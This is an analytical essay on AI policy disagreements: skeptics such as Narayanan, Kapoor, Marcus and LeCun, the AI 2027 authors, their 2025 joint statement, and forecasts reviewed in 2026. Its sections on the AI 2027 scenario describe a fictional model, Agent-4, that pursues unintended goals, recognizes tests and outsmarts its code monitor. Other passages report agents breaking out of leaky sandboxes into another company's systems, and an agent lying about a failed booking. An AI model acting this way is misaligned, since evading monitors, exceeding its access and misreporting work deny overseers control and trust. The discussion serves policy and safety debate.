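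The AI Futures Project compares setting speculative risks aside to the early response to COVID-19. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes so fast. The growthers were right, but a single case chosen in hindsight can't show how often such alarms come true. The AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Its narrower claim, that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety, is more convincing.

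But Narayanan and Kapoor advise more research into speculative risks. They never advise governments to ignore them, and the AI Futures Project admits that it inferred this advice. Astronomers had time to do more research on the asteroid 2024 YR4 because they knew the date of the possible impact, which was seven years away, whereas AI researchers don't know how long they have.

### Freedom and robustness

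Probabilities matter so much because cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. An outcome with value U and a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × U. The analyst adds up these results for each policy and picks the highest total. Some people give human extinction an almost infinite negative value because it would prevent all future lives, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. In Pascal's wager, belief in God is justified in the same way, because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever a believer gives up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the problem also arises with finite values, since a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify stopping AI development altogether.

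The effects of policies are uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely, so an analyst could get even the direction of its effect wrong. They also see no way to quantify a loss of freedom. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licensing rule for AI models limits freedom in this way, while public funding for defenses does not.

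From this they draw two rules for policymakers. The first, value pluralism, is to prefer policies that people with very different values can accept. The second, robustness, is to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if their main assumptions are wrong. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that precaution is sometimes warranted, but restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification.

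The AI Futures Project asks whether the skeptics' own wish to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the test, since people disagree about discrimination too. Where hiring software has already treated applicants unfairly, a regulator can point to evidence of harm. The objection is stronger against rules for harms that nobody has observed yet.

The principle also constrains governments much more than companies. A safety advocate could say that a company building a superintelligence imposes a risk on everyone, including people who reasonably reject its belief that the system is safe and never consented to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state owes people more of an explanation because only the state can punish them for disobeying it. But this explains only why governments need good reasons to act, and does not reduce the risk from the company.

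### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the probability that AI is dangerous. In the example, AI turns out to be either normal or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that a superintelligence could escape control. A government can license a few developers, or it can leave development open and pay for incident reporting and better defenses. The table gives the value of each policy compared with doing nothing.

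| Policy | If AI is normal | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | −8 | +1,000 |
| Reporting and defenses | +2 | +10 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, licensing has an expected value of −8(1 − p) + 1,000p. Reporting and defenses have an expected value of 2(1 − p) + 10p. The two are equal when p is 1%, and licensing is better at any higher probability.

The tournament's median estimates can serve as rough values for p. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, licensing scores about −4.2 and reporting and defenses +2.0. At the AI experts' 3%, licensing scores about +22.2 and reporting and defenses +2.2. Even if the two groups agreed on every number in the table, the superforecasters would recommend reporting and defenses, while the AI experts would recommend licensing.

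Reporting and defenses pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test of robustness because they help whether AI is normal or dangerous. Licensing fails because it does harm if AI is normal. But a government that chooses reporting and defenses over licensing does 10 points better if AI is normal and 990 points worse if AI is dangerous.

Economists who study climate change often use a different test of robustness, which also needs no probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) defines regret as the gap between the best result a government could have had in a given world and the result it gets. The most robust policy is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example, that policy is licensing, which a government could regret by at most 10 points, compared with 990 for reporting and defenses.

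A robust policy need not be mild. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied the regret test to 100 versions of a model of the climate and the economy, and the test favored faster cuts in emissions. Climate researchers can take the payoffs from models, but for AI somebody has to make them up, and can easily do so to suit a favorite policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the +1,000. They doubt that anyone could enforce licensing for long, and they think it would leave many products with the same weaknesses, which attackers could exploit as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If that entry is −50 instead, reporting and defenses are better in both worlds, so the probability no longer matters. But the case then depends entirely on predicting that licensing would backfire, and licensing AI has no close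 precedent either.

### Preparing early without restricting early

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they decline to plan for what might follow it. They compare our position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to wait. It expects transformative AI probably within 25 years, but argues that preparation would make sense even if the danger were 50 or 100 years off. People now wish that earlier generations had acted on climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage.

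In those four cases, earlier generations had fairly clear remedies, such as building more houses or prescribing fewer antibiotics. An equivalent is harder to identify for a technology that nobody can yet describe. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose that governments build general abilities that would be useful in many possible futures.

Winter and Bullock agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about much of the uncertainty and also oppose early restrictions, such as a licensing regime that admits only systems already proven safe. They think governments are bad at predicting technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for instance, regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of it obsolete. But they assume that a transformative technology with military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will need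 years to prepare for it because they have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If governments wait until the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on this capacity. They again argue from expected value, saying that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting money, a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation, which could justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development.

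Winter and Bullock avoid that conclusion by treating harm to innovation as the harm that matters, and relying on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. A safety advocate could answer that people can only draw this lesson from technologies humanity survived.

They also accept that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and that a government could turn such powers against its political enemies, so they don't propose a broad expansion of emergency powers. They do suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) also calls for outside warning signs and responses agreed in advance, because policies that assume developers will stay in control tend to fail when developers lose it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change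 course lacks such triggers.

Capacity-building still depends on having enough time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also recommends investments that would help across scenarios, but warns that many of the preparations it proposes may not be ready if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

### Whether doing without probabilities avoids a judgment

Not knowing the odds of a disaster is different from knowing that they are tiny. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point in *X-Risk Agnosticism* and argues that society should invest something in reducing catastrophic risks unless it can be extremely confident that the odds are tiny, perhaps less than one in a million. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) adds that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think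 people should ignore it even if it isn't.

Chappell's own argument also relies on a disputed probability. It assumes at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and a commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* replied that the sensible starting estimate for any single decade is very small. But Chappell's conclusion is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor already support spending on research and defenses, so he gives them little reason to change their program.

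The skeptics' own rule contains a judgment about the odds. In 2024, they wrote that governments should choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This protects society from overreacting, but they did not also require that the policies be adequate if the risk is high. In the worked example, that omission makes the outcome 990 points worse.

The skeptics openly defend part of this imbalance by placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. A society can adopt such a rule without estimating any probability, just as courts presume defendants innocent whether or not most of them are. But a society can tolerate some guilty people going free, whereas it could not recover from extinction, so anyone who applies the same rule to AI must already believe that the risk is small enough to accept.

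The skeptics' cautious support for competition and open model releases shows this judgment most clearly. These measures fail the skeptics' own test of robustness, because they could do serious harm if the normal technology view is wrong. Supporting them is reasonable for people who think AI will probably be normal, but it relies on that forecast. The skeptics also say in the guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, which makes relying on the forecast riskier. Restricting open models fails the test too, since it would do harm if AI is normal. If governments applied the test strictly, they would neither promote nor prevent open releases, and would leave the decision to the companies that train the models.

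## What other capability skeptics recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor have the most detailed policy program of the capability skeptics, but others want quite different policies. Some want the government to examine models before release, some would let anyone download them, and some would prefer that schools and workplaces refuse to use AI.

### Gary Marcus and review before release

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence. In an October 2025 talk that Zuckerman (2025) summarized in *Govern or Be Governed*, Marcus compared today's enthusiasm to the way ELIZA, an early chatbot, fooled people into treating it as human. He also argued that year that the shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-5 showed that "scaling", the strategy of making models bigger, had reached its limits. Transformer's *SB 53 might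 actually pass* reported the obvious objection that GPT-5 was not much bigger than GPT-4 and so hardly tested the strategy. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

Marcus thinks companies already sell harmful products on a huge scale and leave everyone else to deal with the harm, so his case for regulation doesn't depend on AI progress stopping. His examples in Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, include misinformation and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices.

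Marcus set out his current position in June 2026, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*. President Trump had just signed an executive order encouraging AI companies to test models before release. Marcus welcomed the idea but complained that companies could ignore the order and that it dealt mainly with cybersecurity. It covered almost none of the harms alleged by Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI. He wrote that the industry can't regulate itself, and that the government must examine the full range of known risks before companies release anything they are likely to deploy on a massive scale.

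This is close to the licensing and blocking powers that many safety advocates want, but Marcus would choose models by how many people will use them, not by how much computing went into training them, as the FRONTIER Act does. His rule could cover a companion chatbot built on a small model and miss a very capable model that a company kept for its own researchers. Safety advocates would probably worry more about the company's internal model.

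A month earlier he had seemed much less keen on prior approval. Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026), in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, proposed a series of questions for judging any AI bill. Lawmakers would first replace the word "AI" with "software" and ask whether existing law already deals with the harm. If it doesn't, they would weigh the bill's effects on harm, national security, innovation and competition, and then check its design. Mandatory approval of frontier models failed three of the design tests:

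- **Targeting:** most harm comes from how people deploy a model, and approval applies to the decision to release it.
- **Durability:** users could switch to open models outside the regulator's reach.
- **Enforceability:** no federal agency has the expertise to evaluate the models.

The essay added that approval would protect the four or five companies that can afford the paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same objections to nonproliferation. But the three writers would accept a narrow form of approval that examined only whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would base it partly on the voluntary testing agreements that AI companies already have with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

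This looks like a retreat from 2023, when Marcus proposed at a hearing that the Senate create a system like the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both supported a new federal agency for AI at that hearing, according to Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman*. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), his written answers from a few weeks later, also cited an article calling for an international agency.

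Despite the retreat, his own view seems to have changed little, and the joint essay was probably a compromise among three people. In June 2026 he criticized the White House for testing that was voluntary and focused on cybersecurity, though the joint essay accepted a version with much of both features. He also wrote that he "still" believed in government review before release. In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, he introduced the joint essay to his own readers as more a framework than an endorsement of any bill.

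Marcus has also supported state action. He wanted California's governor to sign the 2024 AI safety bill, and in November 2025 he urged voters to oppose a White House plan to bar states from regulating AI (Marcus 2025). But he attacked a June 2026 Commerce Department export order that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. He wrote that officials had apparently panicked when they learned that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and that the same is true of essentially every language model. He partly blamed Anthropic for overstating the danger and asking for export controls.

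### Yann LeCun and open models

LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, also condemned the order. While Marcus thought it hasty and arbitrary, LeCun thought it wrong in principle to keep foreigners from using the models, and compared it to banning the printing press, as Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*.

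His doubts about language models are much like Marcus's. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said the models mostly store knowledge and repeat it when asked. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. He expected human-level AI to take much longer than two or three years and to require a new kind of system that can deal with the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, is investing in that kind of system.

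LeCun thinks languages, cultures and democracy will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies control the assistants that give everyone their news and answers, because every AI system is biased in some way. He wants many different assistants for the same reason that a country needs many newspapers.

Most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone, so LeCun and colleagues started Project Tapestry. Each partner would train a shared model on its own computers, using its own archives. Partners would exchange only the model's weights, not their data. Anyone could adapt the finished model to a particular language or purpose. LeCun wants governments to encourage their universities and companies to take part.

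LeCun therefore opposes nonproliferation. On November 22, 2026, he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating AI's dangers ever since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control. Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). LeCun was responding to a video of testimony from July 2023, in which Amodei told senators that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user, but can do neither once it has released the model openly. That is true whatever Amodei's motives were, and the two men's real disagreement is about how much harm open release would cause.

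GPT-2 gives LeCun some support. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, withheld the full model in February 2019 for fear that it would flood the internet with fake news. Cornell University researchers later rated the credibility of its output on a ten-point scale, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). The full version scored 6.91, and a version half its size, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72. Holding back the full version therefore achieved very little. But both models were weak by today's standards, so the result is poor evidence about models that can find and exploit flaws in software.

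In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said developers can fine-tune language models (train them a little further) so that they don't give dangerous answers, and he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But if a model is open, anyone else can fine-tune it to stop refusing. LeCun also said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. I doubt safety advocates would object to the comparison, since aviation regulators certify a new jet before it carries passengers.

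He does accept some regulation. In remarks published in January by the CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, he said governments should regulate deployments of AI that may greatly affect people's rights. He opposed regulating research and development because, he said, it lets big technology companies capture the regulator. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) reported the same preference five years earlier.

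But research can cause harm before anyone deploys a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. LeCun later said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the "sandboxes" meant to isolate them were leaky and badly designed. If he is right, regulating sandboxes might have prevented the break-in, but that would mean regulating research and development.

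### Emily Bender and Alex Hanna on labor and accountability

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are more skeptical than Marcus and LeCun. LeCun expects human-level AI eventually, whereas Bender said in Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May episode of their podcast, that she thinks superintelligence will never happen. She describes language models as machines for extruding synthetic text, and AI agents as the same machines connected to other software. Hanna argued that a high score on a coding benchmark doesn't show that a model can do real work, partly because AI companies write many of the benchmarks.

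Their skepticism sometimes goes too far. Hanna dismissed the AI researcher David Krueger's claim that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code, though AI does now write most of it.

These skeptics' recommendations follow from their view of who is responsible for AI's harms. Hanna complained that talk of machines escaping control distracts from the people who decide to connect AI to critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they also want to limit what each system can access. Bender and Hanna's newsletter, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, has criticized OpenAI for shifting the blame for bad legal and medical advice onto its users. It has also covered Amazon's surveillance of delivery drivers, Meta's interest in news articles as training data, and a 24-hour strike at the news organization ProPublica, whose managers wouldn't rule out AI-related layoffs. A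 legislature could respond to these complaints with rules on liability, workplace monitoring, data collection and layoffs. Requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, as safety advocates want, would do little to address them.

The podcast episode was about a panel at which Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause and an international treaty. Bender objected to his comparison with nuclear arms control because those agreements cover governments' own weapons, while an AI treaty would have governments promise to control private companies. The difference is real, but it does not rule out a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict ozone-damaging chemicals made by private companies.

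Hanna's objection is harder for safety advocates to answer. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the panel that people could keep AI's great benefits if they avoided superintelligence. Hanna took this to mean that he was not concerned about the concentration of power in technology companies. If superintelligence is impossible, a law that bans only superintelligence would not change those companies' products or power. A treaty that capped computing power, like Scher and colleagues' draft, would affect the companies much more, but for a reason that Bender and Hanna consider imaginary.

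Bender and Hanna haven't softened their position. They criticized Sanders for "doomer gloom" in December 2025, and in an earlier episode they faulted a Senate report on AI for serving technology companies more than anyone else. Their guest in May, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, warned progressives against allying with safety advocates merely because both groups had quarreled with the same part of the technology industry. But she had liked what labor leaders said at another of Sanders's events about AI companies trying to destroy workers' bargaining power. These skeptics could therefore agree with Sanders about labor while disagreeing with him about extinction.

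### Audrey Watters and refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor share many of Bender and Hanna's complaints about hype, but Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks even calling AI "normal" concedes too much. In her November 2026 talk, she asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*. She doesn't believe AI now works as advertised, and she suspects people have become used to false claims about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position may have changed less than she thinks, since Ohm found early versions of the normal technology argument in the book. Watters admitted that her reading might be ungenerous and that their views might have changed.

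Watters's main complaint is that the word implies a direction. If AI is the latest in a long line of ordinary technologies, it seems to be part of inevitable progress, and people can only adapt. Predictions of doom can leave people feeling just as helpless. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* examined automation in postwar American factories. Noble argued that engineers design what owners and government agencies want but like to present their work as neutral progress, which protects it from political scrutiny. Watters therefore wants people to ask who has the power to decide, and to remember that they can refuse.

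This is an attitude more than a law. A school could act on it by declining to buy a chatbot, for instance. It conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to speed up useful adoption, though not with their belief that people can control the technology. Like those who want a halt, Watters rejects the idea that AI's advance is inevitable. But she thinks they vastly exaggerate what AI can do, and schools can refuse to use it without a treaty.

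### Distrust of companies and of governments

Marcus and LeCun make similar forecasts about language models but recommend different policies because they differ over whom to trust. Marcus wants the government to review models before release because he expects companies to harm the public unless a government stops them. LeCun wants everybody to have the models. He expects the largest companies to use regulation against their competitors, and thinks the public is safer when nobody can shut off access.

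Bender and Hanna distrust the companies as much as Marcus does, but they don't side with AI safety advocates. Bender said neither the safety advocates nor their opponents in the industry represent most people's interests. Maréchal went further and said the technology industry is taking over the US government. Anyone who believes that has little reason to expect a federal licensing agency to restrain the industry.

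A skeptic can also want strict rules because AI executives' warnings seem insincere. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Paul Barrett (2026) treats their apocalyptic talk as a way to avoid both self-regulation and outside regulation. He writes that if Amodei really thinks companies must slow down, he can slow his own. Barrett still wants Congress to act now, starting with small, concrete rules, partly to prepare for "drastic pull-the-plug options" in case they become necessary. A safety advocate could support all of that.

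These few prominent people are not a representative sample of skeptics. Forecasts still matter, since someone who believes, as Bender does, that superintelligence will never exist would have little reason to demand a worldwide halt to it. But on milder measures, such as testing before release or limits on open models, whether a skeptic sides with safety advocates depends at least as much on how much they trust companies and the state as on what they think AI will be able to do.

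## The November 2025 joint statement with the authors of AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with several fellow skeptics about policy, but they agree on a surprising amount with some people who expect superintelligence. On November 12, 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by the two skeptics and members of the *AI 2027* team. It lists eleven points of agreement, five about how AI will develop and six mostly about policy.

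### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. By March 2027, its AI writes code better than the best human engineers. By September, a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it find a year's worth of improvements in AI methods every week. Agent-4 has acquired goals that its makers didn't intend, and it plans to build a successor that will pursue those goals. The safety team finds evidence of this, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to stop. The story has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and another in which it slows down and people stay in control.

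The AI 2027 team described its scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. In November 2025, they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

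### How the statement came about

The two sides first met in public as opponents. MacKenzie's *Live Debate* announced an online debate between Lifland and Kapoor for May 6, 2025, the month after both works appeared. In July, Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, with Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the group together and wrote a first draft of the joint statement from his conversations with the others, who revised it until they thought it represented their views.

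In September, between the workshop and the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. The statement doesn't contradict that, because both sides kept their long-term forecasts and still disagreed "wildly" about the distant future. But they found that the futures they forecast would begin in much the same way.

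### The five forecasts

The first two points concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people whose tasks are taken over by AI will probably be able to move to other tasks, and when AI speeds up one part of AI research, another part will limit overall progress. But both sides agree that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

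The joint statement gives the normal technology view a clearer test than the guide did. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI within ten years would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They consider this unlikely because they don't think a company can create strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models bigger. They think it would need real-world feedback, which would limit how fast it could improve. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. They added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

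The group also agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmark tests by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. An AI agent might usually succeed but occasionally fail in ways a human travel agent wouldn't, such as booking nothing and then lying about it.

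Both groups expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029. They wrote that the world in early 2029 would probably look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

### Alignment and control

The policy part begins with alignment, which nobody has solved. The whole group wants more research on it, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, study its internal workings and supervise systems whose work is hard for people to check. They expect models to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, so they don't want alignment to be the last or only line of defense. They recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and giving none enough power to cause a catastrophe.

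They disagree about how long the other defenses will work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls outside the model will help manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In their scenario, for example, an older model checks every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much smarter. It also recognizes tests, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

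Limiting what a system can access doesn't depend on a clever monitor, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenBrain should never have put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. But OpenBrain did so because Agent-4 was a superhuman hacker and the company feared Chinese spies, and a real company could be tempted to do the same for similar reasons.

The next point would rule out that decision. Its heading is "AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems," but the text underneath covers only current AI systems with autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. The group didn't define "critical", so it's unclear whether the rule covers a power grid or a hospital. The word "autonomous" leaves another gap, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the AI proposes and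 argue that a person was still in control.

According to a footnote to this point, the *AI 2027* team thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important responsibilities to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled, though nobody is close to showing that. Narayanan and Kapoor worry much less about catastrophe, yet they expect humans to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

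### Transparency, audits and government expertise

The group would require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures. It wants developers to publish detailed reports explaining why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors to evaluate models regularly during training and at the end of it. The group also wants stronger protection for employees who report wrongdoing and safe harbors for independent researchers.

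The timing of the audits matters because a company can use a powerful model internally long before selling it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain promises to share models with a British government institute before deployment. But it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute never sees the models it keeps for its own research. An audit during training would cover those models too. The scenario also shows why safety advocates want to protect whistleblowers, since the public first learns of Agent-4 when an insider leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. Narayanan and Kapoor can support the same protections because they want more evidence about how AI fails.

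Governments also need enough technical expertise to follow what AI can do and how its use is spreading. The group thinks governments have a role in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake, and in organizing defenses that AI companies can't set up themselves. For instance, if a new model were good at finding software flaws, hospitals and utilities would have to install the fixes.

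### Diffusion without secrecy

The *AI 2027* team, perhaps surprisingly, endorsed the spread of AI through the economy. The group argued that wider use brings immediate benefits, helps defenders against cyberattacks and other threats, and teaches everyone more about AI's strengths and risks. The last reason fits the scenario, in which OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the company and most officials and journalists underestimate the pace of progress, partly because they have never used those models. The group added that they weren't recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible."

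Their final point is that a secret intelligence explosion, "or anything remotely similar", would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. An intelligence explosion is a rapid gain in capability that could result from recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* predicts one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to prevent it, but a footnote repeats the guide's admission that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs.

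They could agree anyway because the point is about secrecy. The group wants information to flow quickly from companies to the public about:

- trends in the capabilities of the newest models
- the guidelines and constraints that companies try to train into them
- the methods companies use to align and control them
- safety incidents and relevant test results

Publishing all this would help governments respond to an intelligence explosion, and researchers could use it even if no explosion came. But the group didn't say whether an intelligence explosion would be acceptable if everybody could watch it. A safety advocate would probably want to slow it down, and publicity alone doesn't do that.

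### What the group left out

A legislature could not enact the statement as it stands. The group didn't define a frontier developer by computing power, revenue or any other measure. They proposed no penalties, so a company that refused an audit or published a misleading report would face no consequence. They also didn't say which agency should receive reports, or how soon.

They also avoided the measures the two camps disagree about most. They did not mention licensing or open-weight models, and they did not propose giving anyone the power to stop a company. They said governments should be "on the lookout" for a secret intelligence explosion and react "appropriately" to new developments, but they did not specify what officials should do if they found one. A group that edits a text until every member is satisfied will probably drop whatever any member rejects, so these omissions roughly show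 where agreement ended.

The *AI 2027* team wants more than the joint statement calls for. The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, and in it the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a summary on LessWrong, describes global agreements that Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly have endorsed, including an almost total pause in new capabilities around 2035.

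Some omissions also reflect disagreement among safety advocates. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh that most of the project's staff tentatively support, recommends a joint congressional committee on advanced AI and a registry of AI chips. But Marsh is unsure whether export controls do more good than harm, and reports that opinions on them vary within the project.

### The forecasts after a year

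The benchmark forecast looks good and may have been too cautious. The group had said that AI might master tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge and reasoning, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that are easy for people, by 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had achieved a perfect score on the latest version, eight months after leading models had scored under 1%. Neither result strictly fulfills the forecast. Fable 5.2 missed many questions that a specialist might answer, and Astra achieved its perfect score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, compared with 70.3% on the standard setup.

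Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do the corresponding jobs. The *AI 2027* team agreed that there was a gap between scores and job performance but thought it was smaller. They have since come to rely less on one such measure, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, which their older forecasting model used. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague wrote that this method had huge weaknesses, partly because nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be to show that AI could replace a company's programmers. They now put the most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies.

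Their simplest version of the new method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI makes these programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that AI could replace them once the speed-up reaches 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04 times, from a study by the AI evaluator METR. Growing from a gain of 0.04 to 19 would take almost four years.

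The team also graded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. They judged the early 2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate, because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as predicted and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for AI that can replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such an AI would still fall short of strong AGI, but the earlier date makes the team's narrow agreement that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029 look weaker.

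The forecast about flights to Paris is much harder to get wrong. The group said only that continued failure wouldn't surprise them much, so neither success nor failure by 2029 would count strongly against them.

### New science, three years early

The group did badly on new science. When they published the statement, AI's contributions to mathematics were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a paper from the same month, in which mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and equaled it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

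*AI versus mathematics?* (Plus Maths, 2026) reports that by mid-May 2026, AI had clearly begun to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. That summer, an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and holds that all but the simplest of them lie on a single line. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of them do, up from 41.6%.

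In September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, reports that it came from the company's internal language model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced a related result the day before, accused OpenAI of misconduct. OpenAI denies having seen his unpublished work. In October, the company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers from the results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

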